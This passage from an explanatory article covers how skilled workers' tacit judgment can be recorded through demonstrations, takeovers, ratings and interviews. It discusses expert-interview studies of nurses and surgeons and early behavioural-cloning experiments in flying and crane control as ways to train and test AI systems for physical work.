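# Using skilled workers' tacit judgment to train and test AI in physical work

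## Tacit judgment and the ways it can be recorded

Tacit judgment is the ability to tell good action from bad in a skilled task without being able to explain fully how. Truck drivers, nurses, pilots, surgeons and machine operators rely on it, and most acquired it through years of practice. It is useful to developers of AI systems that drive, fly, handle objects or care for patients, because much of what these systems must get right isn't in any manual. But a computer can learn only from a record, and it is unclear what a record of someone's judgment would look like.

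A driver in the left lane of a motorway is closing on a slightly slower car in the right lane, which is behind an even slower truck. If the driver is experienced, they may lift off the accelerator before the car signals or moves, because it will probably pull out to pass the truck. *Anticipatory Driving Competence* (Stahl, Donmez and Jamieson, 2013) used this scene to separate anticipation from reaction. A driver who brakes on seeing the turn signal is reacting to a cue that is plain to anyone. The driver who lifts off earlier has combined several faint cues, such as the kinds of vehicle, their positions and their relative speeds.

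The driver could surely explain some of this. *Defining, Investigating, and Supporting Anticipatory Driving* (Stahl, 2015) defines anticipation as a competence that relies on the conscious perception of visual cues, and a driver who has noticed the truck can mention it. It is harder to say what gap and closing speed make lifting off the accelerator the right move, or why this car looked likely to pull out and the last one did not.

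In *Driving with Foresight*, Mühl, Koob and colleagues tried to measure when drivers first have a hunch. They showed videos of city traffic to 11 ambulance drivers, who drove at least 50,000 km a year, and 26 students, who drove no more than 10,000. Participants pressed a button when they first sensed that another car might enter their lane, and again once they were confident. The ambulance drivers' first press came about a second earlier, though with so few of them the difference could be chance (p = 0.097). A demanding memory task delayed the first press by about a second, which suggests that even a hunch draws on conscious attention.

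### What people know and cannot tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell" in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He had explained why in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he distinguished what a person attends to from what they rely on while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on dozens of small muscular acts. Anyone who attended wholly to those acts would lose the ability to combine them. A cyclist can also ride perfectly well with an entirely wrong idea of how balance works.

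Polanyi also cited an experiment in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. Participants learned to expect the shock after those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were. A researcher would have needed to record their reactions, not just their answers, to see what they had learned.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is merely unsaid, because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise that the listener needs to know. Somatic tacit knowledge sits in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or a trade, and people pick it up by living among those who have it. Riding a bicycle through traffic takes some collective knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*,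 Collins added that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who experiences them. In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but judging how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable is collective knowledge.

A recording could in principle capture relational and somatic knowledge. For relational knowledge, asking the worker is often enough. Somatic knowledge needs sensors that pick up what the body feels as well as what it does. Polanyi's rower feels the blade tearing the water, and a log of oar angles would lose that. It is less clear whether a recording could capture collective knowledge, which Collins thinks nobody can make explicit "as far as we can foresee". But a recording holds instances of what practitioners accept and reject, and with enough instances from enough people, a learning system might find the pattern without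 anyone stating it. Collins (2024) later granted, in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, that neural networks could potentially keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. A fixed set of recordings is not updated in this way, so it will keep reflecting the habits of the place and year in which it was made.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's predictable preferences about texts can be captured by explicit criteria. They gathered 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts, from mathematical proofs to jokes, and set up 42 prediction tasks. For each task, they tried to predict the judgments from checks that a program can run, then added criteria written in words, and then trained a model directly on the texts and judgments. The directly trained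 model predicted more than the criteria did. Checks and written criteria together accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61 to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The gap tended to widen as more people took part in the judgment, which fits Collins's account of collective knowledge. Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the gap but do not call it tacit knowledge. None of the tasks was physical, so the study did not test somatic knowledge, and its results are only an encouraging analogy for the work of nurses and drivers.

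### How a machine learns from a record

An AI system's *policy* is the part that turns what the system senses into actions. In a self-driving truck, the policy uses camera images and speed to control steering and braking. A policy contains many adjustable numbers, and training changes them to improve the actions.

In *imitation learning*, the policy learns to copy a person. Developers record people doing the whole task and divide these demonstrations into moments. At each moment, the computer compares the action the policy would have chosen with the one the person took, and adjusts the policy to reduce the difference. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy acts on its own, often in a simulator, and receives a number, called the *reward*, for how well it did. Over many trials, the policy shifts towards actions that bring more reward.

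Developers can combine the two. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go from human games and from playing against itself. The rules of Go supply the reward, because every game ends in a win or a loss. No such rule scores how smoothly a driver merges into traffic or how well a nurse turns a patient in bed. If nobody can write a formula for the reward, a computer may be able to estimate one from what experts do and approve of.

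### Four channels

Experts' tacit judgment can be recorded when they do a task, take over from a machine that is doing it, rate or compare behaviour, or explain their decisions.

Recording experts as they do the task is easiest where ordinary work already runs through instrumented controls. A truck with sensors can log steering and braking during hours the driver would have driven anyway. Recording is harder when an expert such as a nurse has to work through a robot's arms. The log also doesn't fully capture the driver's judgment. In the motorway scene, as Stahl and colleagues point out, a defensive driver lifts off the accelerator and an aggressive one speeds up to get past, though both anticipate the same conflict. Another driver foresees the conflict and deliberately does nothing, which leaves the same pedal record as noticing nothing. The log also reflects the body that produced it. *Intelligence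 Across Embodiments* likens the sensing and movement of different robots to different vocabularies, and the difference between a human hand and a gripper is probably greater still.

In a takeover, the machine does the task until the expert steps in. The record holds the moment of the takeover and the correction, which is whatever the expert does while in control. Experts may watch for hours to produce a few seconds of data. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, worked out what a robot's designers could infer from the simplest intervention, switching the robot off. Because the person could have left the off button alone, pressing it implies that they preferred the path so far, followed by standing still, to the path the robot was about to take. This inference assumes that the person foresaw that path correctly, and people also take over for reasons unrelated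 to any error. The record also omits anything the expert noticed but did not act on.

Experts can rate or compare behaviours without operating the controls themselves. They either score one behaviour or choose the better of two. This puts nobody at risk, and experts can judge behaviour that they could not produce themselves. Their judgments depend a good deal on what they are shown. Polanyi recalls that the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only in a film of him walking. A surgeon scoring a video may likewise miss something because they cannot feel the resistance of the tissue.

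What a preference reveals also depends on the options offered. Jeon and colleagues use a simple example of a robot that has to get past a rug. One path crosses the rug and another goes round it, and both reach the goal. A preference for the second path is evidence that the rug is best avoided, but not evidence about the goal, because both paths reach it. A demonstration of the second path rules out more possibilities, because the person could have chosen any path.

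Of the four methods, only explanation can show that a driver foresaw a conflict but did nothing. In *Expert Drivers' Prospective Thinking-Aloud to Enhance Automated Driving Technologies*, Grahn, Kujala and colleagues (2020) had driving instructors say aloud, in real traffic, what they expected to happen next. They wanted to find situations in which automated vehicles might need the same foresight. Explanation also brings out knowledge that experts could put into words but haven't, which no sensor would detect. But explaining takes up attention, and if Polanyi is right, attending to the details of a skill disrupts it. It leaves out whatever the expert cannot put into words, and interviews have other failings, including sincere accounts that are wrong.

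### From comparisons to a reward

Comparisons offer the simplest route to a reward. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each behaviour a hidden score, here the reward r, and supposes that the behaviour with the higher score wins usually, though not always:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

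The function exp raises the number 2.718 to the power in the brackets. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives an equivalent form in which only the gap between the rewards appears:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the truck eased off early in merge A, which has a reward of 3, and braked late in merge B, which has a reward of 2. The gap is 1, so an expert should prefer A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73% of the time. The figure is 50% with no gap, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3.

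Training runs this calculation backwards, from the experts' verdicts to the unknown rewards. A neural network gives each behaviour a number, which is arbitrary at first. For each pair of behaviours, the formula turns their numbers into a probability for the expert's verdict, and training adjusts the network to raise that probability. If the network gave A a 73% chance, the adjustment is larger when the expert chose B than when the expert chose A. After enough pairs, the network can score behaviour that no expert has seen, and reinforcement learning can use that score as its reward.

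Adding 10 to every reward would change none of these probabilities, so comparisons alone cannot settle whether the better of two merges was good enough to be safe. Jeon and colleagues also multiply the rewards by a factor, β, for how reliably the person picks the better option. The Bradley–Terry model is the case where β is 1. When the reward gap is 1, the person has an 88% chance of picking the better option if β is 2, and a 62% chance if β is 0.5. Developers cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether an expert is judging a large difference unreliably or a small one reliably. The same formula covers demonstrations if the denominator includes every path the person could have taken. Nobody observes that set of options, so the developers have to guess it and may be wrong.

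### Who the expert is

Papers in this field use "expert" for very different people. For Grahn and colleagues, it means a skilled operator with long practice in the occupation. They checked the instructors' skill with a hazard prediction test before any of them drove. In robotics, it often means a teleoperator, someone trained to control a robot remotely. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) defines human demonstrations as recordings of people teleoperating a robot, and its examples are folding laundry and tidying a room. A teleoperator is good at the robot's controls but may have no background in the work the robot is learning. Similarly, paid raters who score clips of truck driving may never have driven a truck for a living.

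Elsewhere the expert is a computer program. It needs only a reward function and the formula above, which gives the probability of each choice, and it can answer millions of comparisons. Researchers like such simulated experts because they are cheap and because the right answer is known in advance.

What each later study shows depends on whether its data came from skilled operators, teleoperators or a simulated expert. Results with skilled operators bear directly on the judgment of an occupation. Studies with teleoperators can show that people are able to pass on bodily skill through a machine, but they provide little evidence about nursing or trucking. Studies with a simulated expert test whether an algorithm can recover a judgment that already exists as a formula. Such a judgment is not tacit, and an algorithm that recovers it could still fail with a person whose choices follow no such formula.

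### Training data and test data

Developers can use a recorded judgment to train the policy or hold it back to test the finished system. Testing takes far fewer judgments than training, but they have to be more accurate, because a wrong standard in a test misleads everyone who reads the score, while one wrong label among a hundred thousand training examples does little harm.

The same verdicts cannot be used for both training and testing, because a policy trained to satisfy them may score well on them whether or not it drives well. Spangher and colleagues kept a tenth of their data for the final test and split the data by context, so that texts written in response to the same question were never on both sides of the split. The equivalent in driving would be to keep all the clips from one junction, or from one driver, on the same side.

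Their results also give a reason to include experts in testing when training relies on written criteria. As their preference models put more weight on articulated criteria, the models lost more of the unarticulated preference, but the reverse did not hold. If the same is true of physical work, a system trained on a checklist could keep getting better at meeting it while producing work that a skilled operator would consider worse, and a test built from the same checklist would not detect the decline.

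## What interviews and field observation get out of skilled workers

AI developers first tried to capture expertise by having experts explain it. In the 1980s they built *expert systems*, programs that reached conclusions by chaining together if–then rules. A rule for a fire service might be "if the smoke is dark and the roof is timber, keep crews off the roof." A computer could apply thousands of such rules in moments, but someone had to get them out of an expert first. That step was so slow and left so many gaps that developers came to call it the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*.

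In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, Klein and MacGregor (1988) gave several reasons why experts' knowledge is hard to elicit. Experts have practised their routine work until it is automatic, so they have little to say about it. Interviewers also tended to ask for knowledge in the form the computer program needed. A diagnostician who never thinks in fault trees (branching diagrams of everything that could go wrong) may misdescribe their own work when asked to fill one in. People are also bad at noticing what is missing from an outline they are given. Even a full catalogue of experts' facts and procedures would not fully explain their skill, much as grammar and vocabulary do not explain fluent speech.

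### The critical decision method

Gary Klein and his colleagues switched from asking for rules to asking about a single difficult event. They developed this *critical decision method* in a project with fire commanders, according to Klein's web page *Critical Decision Method*. The choice of event matters because experts struggle to describe a routine job and have no expertise to draw on in a wholly unfamiliar one. Klein and MacGregor wanted incidents in between, where "expertise is stretched far enough to become visible".

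The interviewer first helps the expert choose an incident, usually from the past three months, that someone with less experience might have handled badly. The expert recounts it with few interruptions. The two then go over it again, often with a sketch map, to build a timeline of what the expert saw and did. This tends to reveal contradictions.

On the next pass, the interviewer stops wherever the expert's understanding of the situation changed and asks what they had noticed, which in a fire might be the colour of the smoke. The interviewer also asks what the expert was trying to achieve, what else they could have done, what information they wished they had, and whether an earlier case came to mind. One commander had ordered a crowd back after remembering a billboard that crashed into the street when its supports burned away.

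Interviewers also ask how a less experienced officer would have acted and where that officer would most likely go wrong. The answers are especially useful to an AI developer because they point to situations in which copying an average worker would produce the wrong behaviour.

Watching people at work cannot easily replace these interviews. Researchers cannot schedule a difficult fire, and a commander fighting one is unlikely to agree to think aloud. Simulation solves part of this problem. Militello, Salwei and colleagues, in *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, put 102 anaesthesiologists through four staged emergencies and used interviews to study their decisions. Researchers who stage an emergency can also compare what the doctor remembers with what happened.

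### Decisions without a comparison of options

The fire commanders rarely reported considering more than one option. They recognised the situation as a familiar type, and this brought a usual response to mind. Klein and MacGregor call this *recognition-primed* decision making. In textbook decision analysis, by contrast, people list their options, estimate the value and probability of each outcome, and pick the option with the highest expected value.

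In the simplest case, the commander recognises the situation and acts. One commander realised that a fire in a laundry chute had spread through the top floor of an apartment building and called a second alarm. With a little more time, a commander may first picture the action being carried out. In the most complicated case, a commander had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass and considered equipment one piece at a time, without comparing the options. The commander first thought of the standard harness but saw that it would not work, then rejected a second piece of equipment, and settled on a ladder belt after thinking it through.

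If this account is right, most of the skill lies in recognising what kind of situation it is, and a record of chosen actions leaves that out. The Bradley–Terry model also requires experts to compare two behaviours, which on this account they seldom do at work, though they may still do it well.

The evidence for this account comes mostly from what commanders said afterwards. Klein and MacGregor also found that the cues behind these quick decisions were the hardest to recover, because the experts were less conscious of them. The method therefore works least well for the most tacit judgments.

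### What neonatal nurses notice

Nurses in neonatal intensive care watch for necrotising enterocolitis, an infection that kills part of a baby's bowel and is fatal in 20 to 40% of cases. Its early signs are slight, and most babies in the unit show some of them at some point. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the critical decision method to find out how nurses tell when the signs matter.

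The study included 19 nurses from three hospitals. Fourteen had at least five years in neonatal intensive care and had been nominated as experts by their managers, and the other five had one to three years. In interviews of up to two hours, each nurse recalled a baby they had rightly suspected of having the disease. The interviewers then asked for a hunch that had turned out wrong and a case the nurse had missed. Without those last two questions, every cue would have looked reliable. Militello divided the accounts into 117 points at which a nurse's assessment changed, and coded the cues and the nurse's level of concern at each.

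Nursing textbooks already listed the common signs, but mostly as a single list that did not separate early signs from late ones. The nurses knew which signs come first and which combinations matter. Militello drew three rules from their accounts:

- One or two early digestive signs, such as a growing girth or hidden blood in the stool, make the nurse suspect the disease and look for more.
- Two or more of these together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, usually lead the nurse to call a doctor or the charge nurse, so that feeding can stop.
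- Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, means calling the doctor at once.

Experienced nurses also searched the baby's chart for a harmless explanation of each sign. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review of similar studies, also found that nurses followed patterns over time and compared a patient's present state with an earlier one.

Turning the interviews into data also took judgment. Two coders worked separately on a fifth of the 117 points. Corrected for chance, their agreement was about 0.81 out of 1 for both cues and concern, but only 0.50 for the nurse's actions. Militello was surprised that the less experienced nurses assessed babies in much the same way as the experts, and suggested that two years might be enough to learn how. Alternatively, the experts may have been better in some way the interviews did not capture. The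 study did not test the rules on new patients, and whether nurses' concern predicts deterioration is a separate question.

### What surgeons leave out

The critical decision method is a form of *cognitive task analysis*, which uses interviews, observation and thinking aloud to uncover the cues and decisions behind skilled work. Researchers have used it to measure how much experts omit when they explain a procedure unaided.

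Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons with reputations as outstanding teachers while they taught a colonoscopy to junior doctors. The surgeons were told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The researchers then interviewed them in detail and drew up a checklist of 26 steps and another of decision points. While teaching, the surgeons mentioned 46 to 61% of the steps but explained how to do only 26 to 50%. They described 25 to 43% of the decisions, which included how hard they could push the scope without causing harm.

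Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to experts losing conscious access to the parts of a skill as it becomes automatic. But the checklists came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so between them they could name every missing item when asked the right questions. Much of what they left out was therefore what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could state but haven't. The surgeons may have omitted more than the checklists show, because the checklists could not include anything that none of them put into words. Naming a decision is also easier than explaining how to make it. For example, a surgeon can say that one must judge how hard to push without being able to say how hard that is.

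*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar experiment on cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the neck. Three experts taught the procedure, and this time the researchers recruited three more surgeons to help establish the full list of actions and decisions. When teaching, the experts left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In the interviews, the experts described 44% of the list unprompted and 66% with prompting. The third still missing is a good reason to interview several experts for any one task.

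It is expensive work. Sullivan and colleagues put the cost at 30 to 35 hours of effort for each hour of expertise captured.

Trainees seem to benefit from what the interviews recover. LearnLab's *Cognitive task analysis* page describes a well-known 1987 study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex. Researchers analyzed what the experts looked at, and a short lesson then brought novices close to expert performance. *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of 15 studies, reports four that compared conventional cognitive task analysis with none. Outcomes such as training results were better with the analysis by 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect, though gaps in Johnson's references make the figures hard to check. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, add that earlier studies changed the lesson's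 design as well as its content, so the interviews may not account for all of the improvement. A machine might also learn much less from the same words than a human trainee, who brings eyes, hands and common sense to the lesson.

### From a nurse's cue to AI data

Militello's second rule, about digestive signs combined with signs of infection, could supply a test scenario, a scoring criterion and a set of labels for a system that monitors premature babies and decides when to call a doctor.

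In the scenario, at two in the morning, a baby's girth has increased and there is hidden blood in the stool. At four the baby turns pale and less active, and by six the abdomen is hard. To get full marks, the system must call the doctor after the four o'clock check and before six. It loses some marks if it calls at two and fails if it waits until six. The test also needs a second baby who has the same signs at two but then recovers, because otherwise a system that called the doctor about every baby would score well.

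Experienced nurses review recordings of real babies and label each hour "no concern", "keep watching", "call", or "call at once". They must see only what was known at that hour, because a nurse who knows that the baby later fell ill will find warning signs throughout the recording.

The nurses' labels can also capture what the rule leaves out. Militello's framework doesn't specify how much a baby's girth must grow before it matters, and one of its signs of infection is simply the look of the baby, which no programmer could turn into a formula. A developer can still learn from that sign that the system needs a camera as well as a heart monitor, and that nurses should label recordings in which the baby is visible. Developers can use the interviews to decide what to record and which moments to ask about, then get the judgment itself from the nurses' labels.

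The same steps would work for a truck driver's cue. *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (2026), a paper on automated trucks that follow a human-driven one, gives gradual braking downhill as an example of a skilled driver's strategy. A test could start a loaded truck at the top of a long descent and score how early and how gently it slows. According to the paper, drivers' adaptations are also sometimes close to risky, so the automated truck has to distinguish expert judgment from unsafe habit. Interviews are a poor way to make that distinction because a driver may describe a bad habit as confidently as a good one.

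Some recent interviews about automated vehicles involve no professional drivers. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) interviewed experts, including behavioural researchers and a consultant on driving strategy, who worked through an online questionnaire while the interviewer mostly listened. This method can collect opinions on how a car should behave, but it is very different from helping a driver recount a near miss.

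### Language models as interviewers

Language models have changed what developers want from an interview. *BC Protocol* (2026) points out that older methods aimed at precise if–then rules, whereas a language model can learn from reasoning in ordinary sentences. The paper proposes structured conversations between two experts to produce this data. The experts still have to put their reasoning into words, but it no longer has to fit a rigid format.

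AI models can also conduct the interviews. *LLMREI* (2025) tested two interviewing bots built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but they gathered software requirements from people playing roles. Johnson describes a closer case, a 2025 study of transport work by van den Bent and colleagues. AI-led interviews took 10 minutes, compared with 35 for human-led ones. They missed about 20 to 30% of the concepts that came up in the human-led interviews, and on average the expert had never mentioned 19 to 32% of the content the AI generated. The added content may do more harm in training data than the omissions, because a developer could mistake it for the expert's knowledge. Newer models may well do better on both.

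A model can also infer an expert's method from examples of the expert's work, without an interview. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics tutoring. They gave GPT-4o a set of 320 conversations in which a child had made a mistake, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, and asked it to write down the steps the experts were following. They compared the result with a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

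The researchers then analysed replies to pupils' mistakes from 456 people who had never tutored mathematics and had seen one set of steps or none. GPT-4o scored the replies on a ten-point scale. The steps inferred from the experts' replies narrowed the gap between novices and experts by about half a point more than the steps from the interviews did. Steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations helped novices about as much as the interview steps, so the extra improvement seems to have come from the experts' behaviour.

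The replies were more caring but not significantly more useful. The experts' framework listed encouragement as only one of ten options, while the inferred steps called for it twice, so this difference in layout may explain part of the result. Tutors' replies are also already text, whereas a model doing the same for a nurse or a driver would have to work from video and sensor readings. The study offers no evidence on how well a model would do this.

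### Invented reasons

A long-standing objection to all such interviews is that people make up reasons for what they did and sincerely believe them. Klein and MacGregor, citing the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, warn that "why" questions invite people to elaborate and make them appear to know more about their own thinking than they do. Memory is also a problem, because people recall vivid cases more easily than typical ones.

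The critical decision method reduces the risk by asking what the expert saw and when, and by placing the answers on a timeline. The risk remains because experts can misremember a plausible cue as easily as a plausible reason. A better safeguard is to test the cue. Developers can prepare cases that differ only in the baby's colour, for example, and ask nurses how worried they would be about each. Klein and MacGregor recommend a similar method for corroborating interviews, in which researchers vary the cues, record the judgments, and fit an equation to estimate how much weight each cue carries. If colour makes no difference to the nurses' answers, they probably did not rely on it. A cue that does change their answers is useful for predicting their judgment, even if their account of how they use it is wrong.

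### Withheld knowledge

Workers may also withhold what they know if it could help to replace them. The nurses and surgeons in these studies were helping to train new colleagues, so their openness is little evidence of what a truck driver would tell a company that is trying to build a driverless truck.

Koehl (2023), in *Launching the first-ever Million Mile Driver Advisory Board*, gives Waabi's own account of how the company, which develops self-driving trucks, consulted veteran drivers. Seven drivers, each with between one and three million miles of experience, met for two days in March 2023 at Waabi's San Francisco office. They discussed driving behaviour, liability and unusual situations, as well as details such as soft shoulders, detours and rocks that crack windows. Koehl admits that relations between drivers and the industry are traditionally tense, but describes these drivers as enthusiastic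 and says they knew their advice would eventually reach the software.

Koehl does not report what the drivers advised about any of these situations, how Waabi recorded it, or whether it changed how the trucks drive. The account is evidence that some veteran drivers will talk to a developer, but it contains no usable training or test data. The seven drivers were also not typical, since three were trainers or managers, who are used to explaining the job and have less to lose if driving jobs disappear. Koehl writes that Waabi wants every truck driver to be able to retire as one. Waabi reported in *From closed course to public roads* (2025) that by October 2025 it had validated its system on a closed course with no human on board.

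When drivers withhold what they know, developers can recover some of it by interviewing people from several employers, since one driver may mention what another holds back. Retired drivers have less reason to withhold anything, though their knowledge becomes outdated. Neither approach helps if a whole workforce distrusts the project, and an automated interviewer could make matters worse. Johnson notes that experts who do not trust an AI interviewer may give it shallow answers. Recording the work itself makes developers less dependent on what workers choose to say, but they still need drivers who will agree to be recorded and drive as they normally would.

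## Experiments that copy expert control: flying, cranes and ultrasound

Copying skill from recordings is older than the critical decision method. *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints* (Suc and Bratko, 1999) traces the idea to a 1964 balancing experiment. The computer scientist Donald Michie later named the method *behavioural cloning*. It is the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a program learns directly from recorded pairs of situation and action, without anyone having to explain the skill.

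### Learning to Fly

Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie published the best-known early experiment, *Learning to Fly*, in 1992. Three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times, using a mouse and keyboard. The plan was always to take off, climb to 2,000 feet, fly out, turn back, line up with the runway and land. Bain and Sammut (2001) report in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* that whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator logged the aircraft's position, angle and speed as well as the control settings. The 90 flights produced about 90,000 log entries.

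A pilot's action responds to something that happened at least a second earlier, so the researchers paired each action with an earlier state of the aircraft. They had to guess the delay. Pilots also act on where they expect the aircraft to be, much as the experienced driver lifts off the accelerator before the other car moves.

A program called C4.5 then turned the log into *decision trees*, which are branching questions that end in an action. It built one tree for each of the four controls in each of the seven stages. One pilot's take-off tree, for example, pulled the nose up once the aircraft was moving and stopped when the nose reached a set angle. In the left turn, one tree banked the aircraft and another pulled back on the stick whenever the wings tilted. Together they produced a coordinated turn, although nothing in the program linked them.

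The trees flew the whole flight plan, from take-off to landing, with a good deal of help from the researchers, who divided the flight into stages and wrote the code that determined when each stage ended. They also simplified each tree step by step until it could no longer control the aircraft, then kept the simplest version that worked.

They modelled each pilot separately because people fly the same plan in different ways. One pilot may hold altitude with the throttle and another by tipping the nose up and down. A program that learned from both could make both corrections, or neither. A developer who pools the logs of defensive and aggressive truck drivers faces the same problem.

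The copies flew more smoothly than the pilots. Michie and two colleagues had seen this *clean-up effect* in 1990, when they copied people balancing a simulated pole. Logs of human control contain many slips, and corrections after lapses of attention. Simplifying the tree removes these because they follow no consistent pattern, and leaves the regular part of the skill. In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Bratko (1997) reports that the effect appeared occasionally in every task studied by then, including crane control and a machining process. Simplifying the tree does not remove a mistake that a pilot makes on every flight, because nothing in the logs distinguishes it from skill.

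### Compounding error

Bain and Sammut warn that a copy can fail entirely in situations outside the recorded ones. A copy's own mistakes tend to lead it into such situations. A small mistake takes it slightly off any path the expert flew, where its training is less useful, so it makes another mistake and drifts further. This is known as *compounding error*.

Suppose a system trained to copy an expert makes one wrong move in 10,000 in familiar situations. If it always recovers at once, a task of 100 steps will contain 0.01 wrong moves on average. If it never recovers, every step after the first mistake is also wrong, and the average rises to about 0.5, fifty times as many. In general, for an error rate ε and a task of T steps, the expected number of wrong moves is εT with immediate recovery and up to about εT²/2 without it. In that worst case, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples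 the expected number of wrong moves.

Expertise makes this worse, because a good pilot rarely gets into trouble and so rarely records how to get out of it. Adding random disturbances during recording helps somewhat, because the pilot has to correct for them. In the best-known remedy, a method called DAgger, the expert specifies what to do in the situations the copy reaches.

Another approach is to learn the expert's goals separately from how to use the controls to reach them. The early copies had no goals and only reacted to the current state. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut had a program learn a pilot's goal settings separately from the skill of reaching them. They could then reuse the learned manoeuvres on a flight path that included new ones. Developers now mostly use neural networks instead of decision trees. These networks can work directly from camera images, but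 they still learn from pairs of situation and action and still drift.

### What crane operators said and did

The crane experiments compared what people said with what they did. The task was to move a container from the shore to a ship as fast as possible without leaving it swinging on its rope. According to Suc and Bratko, the simulator had the dimensions and masses of real cranes in the port of Koper, Slovenia, but the operators were six student volunteers. Urbančič (2001), in *Learning and understanding human skill*, adds that they saw only moving columns on a screen and were not told they were controlling a crane. Each practised for 200 trials, or 8 to 10 hours, and all six learned the task, though this did not make them skilled crane operators.

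The researchers asked the crane operators to describe their skill so that a novice could learn it or a programmer could write it down. One operator's instructions included changing the force "a little before" the swing reached its maximum. Bratko reports that control programs based on such instructions never worked, because the operators did not know exactly what they were doing. Urbančič adds that people's descriptions can contradict the recordings of their own performance. The instructions still helped show what the operators paid attention to. The operators described trends and turning points, while the copying programs of the time used exact speeds and angles.

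The descriptions sometimes helped other people, too. After the six volunteers discussed their strategies, they did 50 more trials, and two improved significantly. One cut their best time from about 76 seconds to 57 and credited the improvement to learning a single number. The advice only confused another volunteer, who had no settled strategy.

Bratko describes a more direct comparison between explaining a skill and recording it. Eight students learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart, again without knowing what the system was. Two of those who succeeded then tried to write a program to balance it. After about a week, none of their programs could complete the task, although a one-line formula can. One of the two later recorded two careful ten-second runs and gave them to a learning program, which produced several controllers that worked. By then the student knew the system was a pole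 on a cart and could watch an animation of it, so the recordings had some advantages over the earlier attempt.

But the successful copy changed the direction of the push about five times as often as the student did, and its movements looked more like those of the textbook formula. A copy can therefore succeed at a task without capturing the person's judgment. This matters little if the task has a clear goal, such as keeping a pole upright, but much more if the expert's way of doing it is the only standard.

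Suc and Bratko tried to recover the operator's strategy. Most earlier copies had gone straight from the state of the crane to a force. Typically well under half of them worked, and small changes to the task disrupted them. Suc and Bratko instead used a program to learn, from a run by the fastest operator, how fast the trolley should move at each position and rope angle. A separate model, learned from how the crane responded, then supplied the force needed to reach that speed.

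The result was a rule that a person could read. The trolley should speed up on the first part of the trip and slow down later. Throughout, it should go faster as the rope angle increases and slower as the angle decreases, which damps the swing. The best controller based on this rule finished in 38 seconds, compared with 51 for the fastest human run. The researchers had also added their own knowledge of the task and tried many settings, so this result can't be attributed to the operator's record alone. When they filled in the rule with random curves and only basic facts about the task, 75 of 90 controllers still finished within the three-minute limit.

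Earlier attempts to copy the crane operators with decision trees worked best on slow, cautious runs. Fast operators let the load swing and then stopped it with exact timing, which the trees could not reproduce. A developer who keeps only the recordings that are easiest to copy may therefore discard those of the best operators.

More recent work has applied the same idea to working professionals. *Reversing The Lens* (2025) used archived records of operators tuning a particle accelerator to map how they divided the problem into subtasks and how those divisions changed with expertise. Its aim was to understand the operators, and it provides no evidence that a machine could take over the tuning.

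### Inferring the reward behind the behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses an expert's behaviour to infer the reward the expert seems to be pursuing. If it succeeds, a policy could optimise the same reward in situations the expert never recorded, and perhaps outperform the expert.

The simplest version describes each behaviour with a few measurable *features* and adds them up, each multiplied by a weight:

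R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here f₁ might measure how hard a truck brakes and f₂ how many seconds it loses. The developers choose the features, and the program searches for weights under which the expert's choice scores at least as well as the alternatives.

Usually many sets of weights pass that test. Suppose a truck driver lets a car merge and could have done it in three ways:

| Option | Braking (units) | Time lost (seconds) |
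|---|---|---|
| Ease off early | 1 | 3 |
| Brake late | 4 | 1 |
| Drop far back | 0 | 8 |

The driver eases off early. If each unit of braking adds 1 penalty point and each second adds d points, easing off early totals 1 + 3d, braking late 4 + d, and dropping far back 8d. The driver's choice has the lowest penalty for any d between 0.2 and 1.5. Braking one more unit at the next merge to save two seconds would be worthwhile only if d is above 0.5, and the driver's choice at the first merge doesn't show whether it is.

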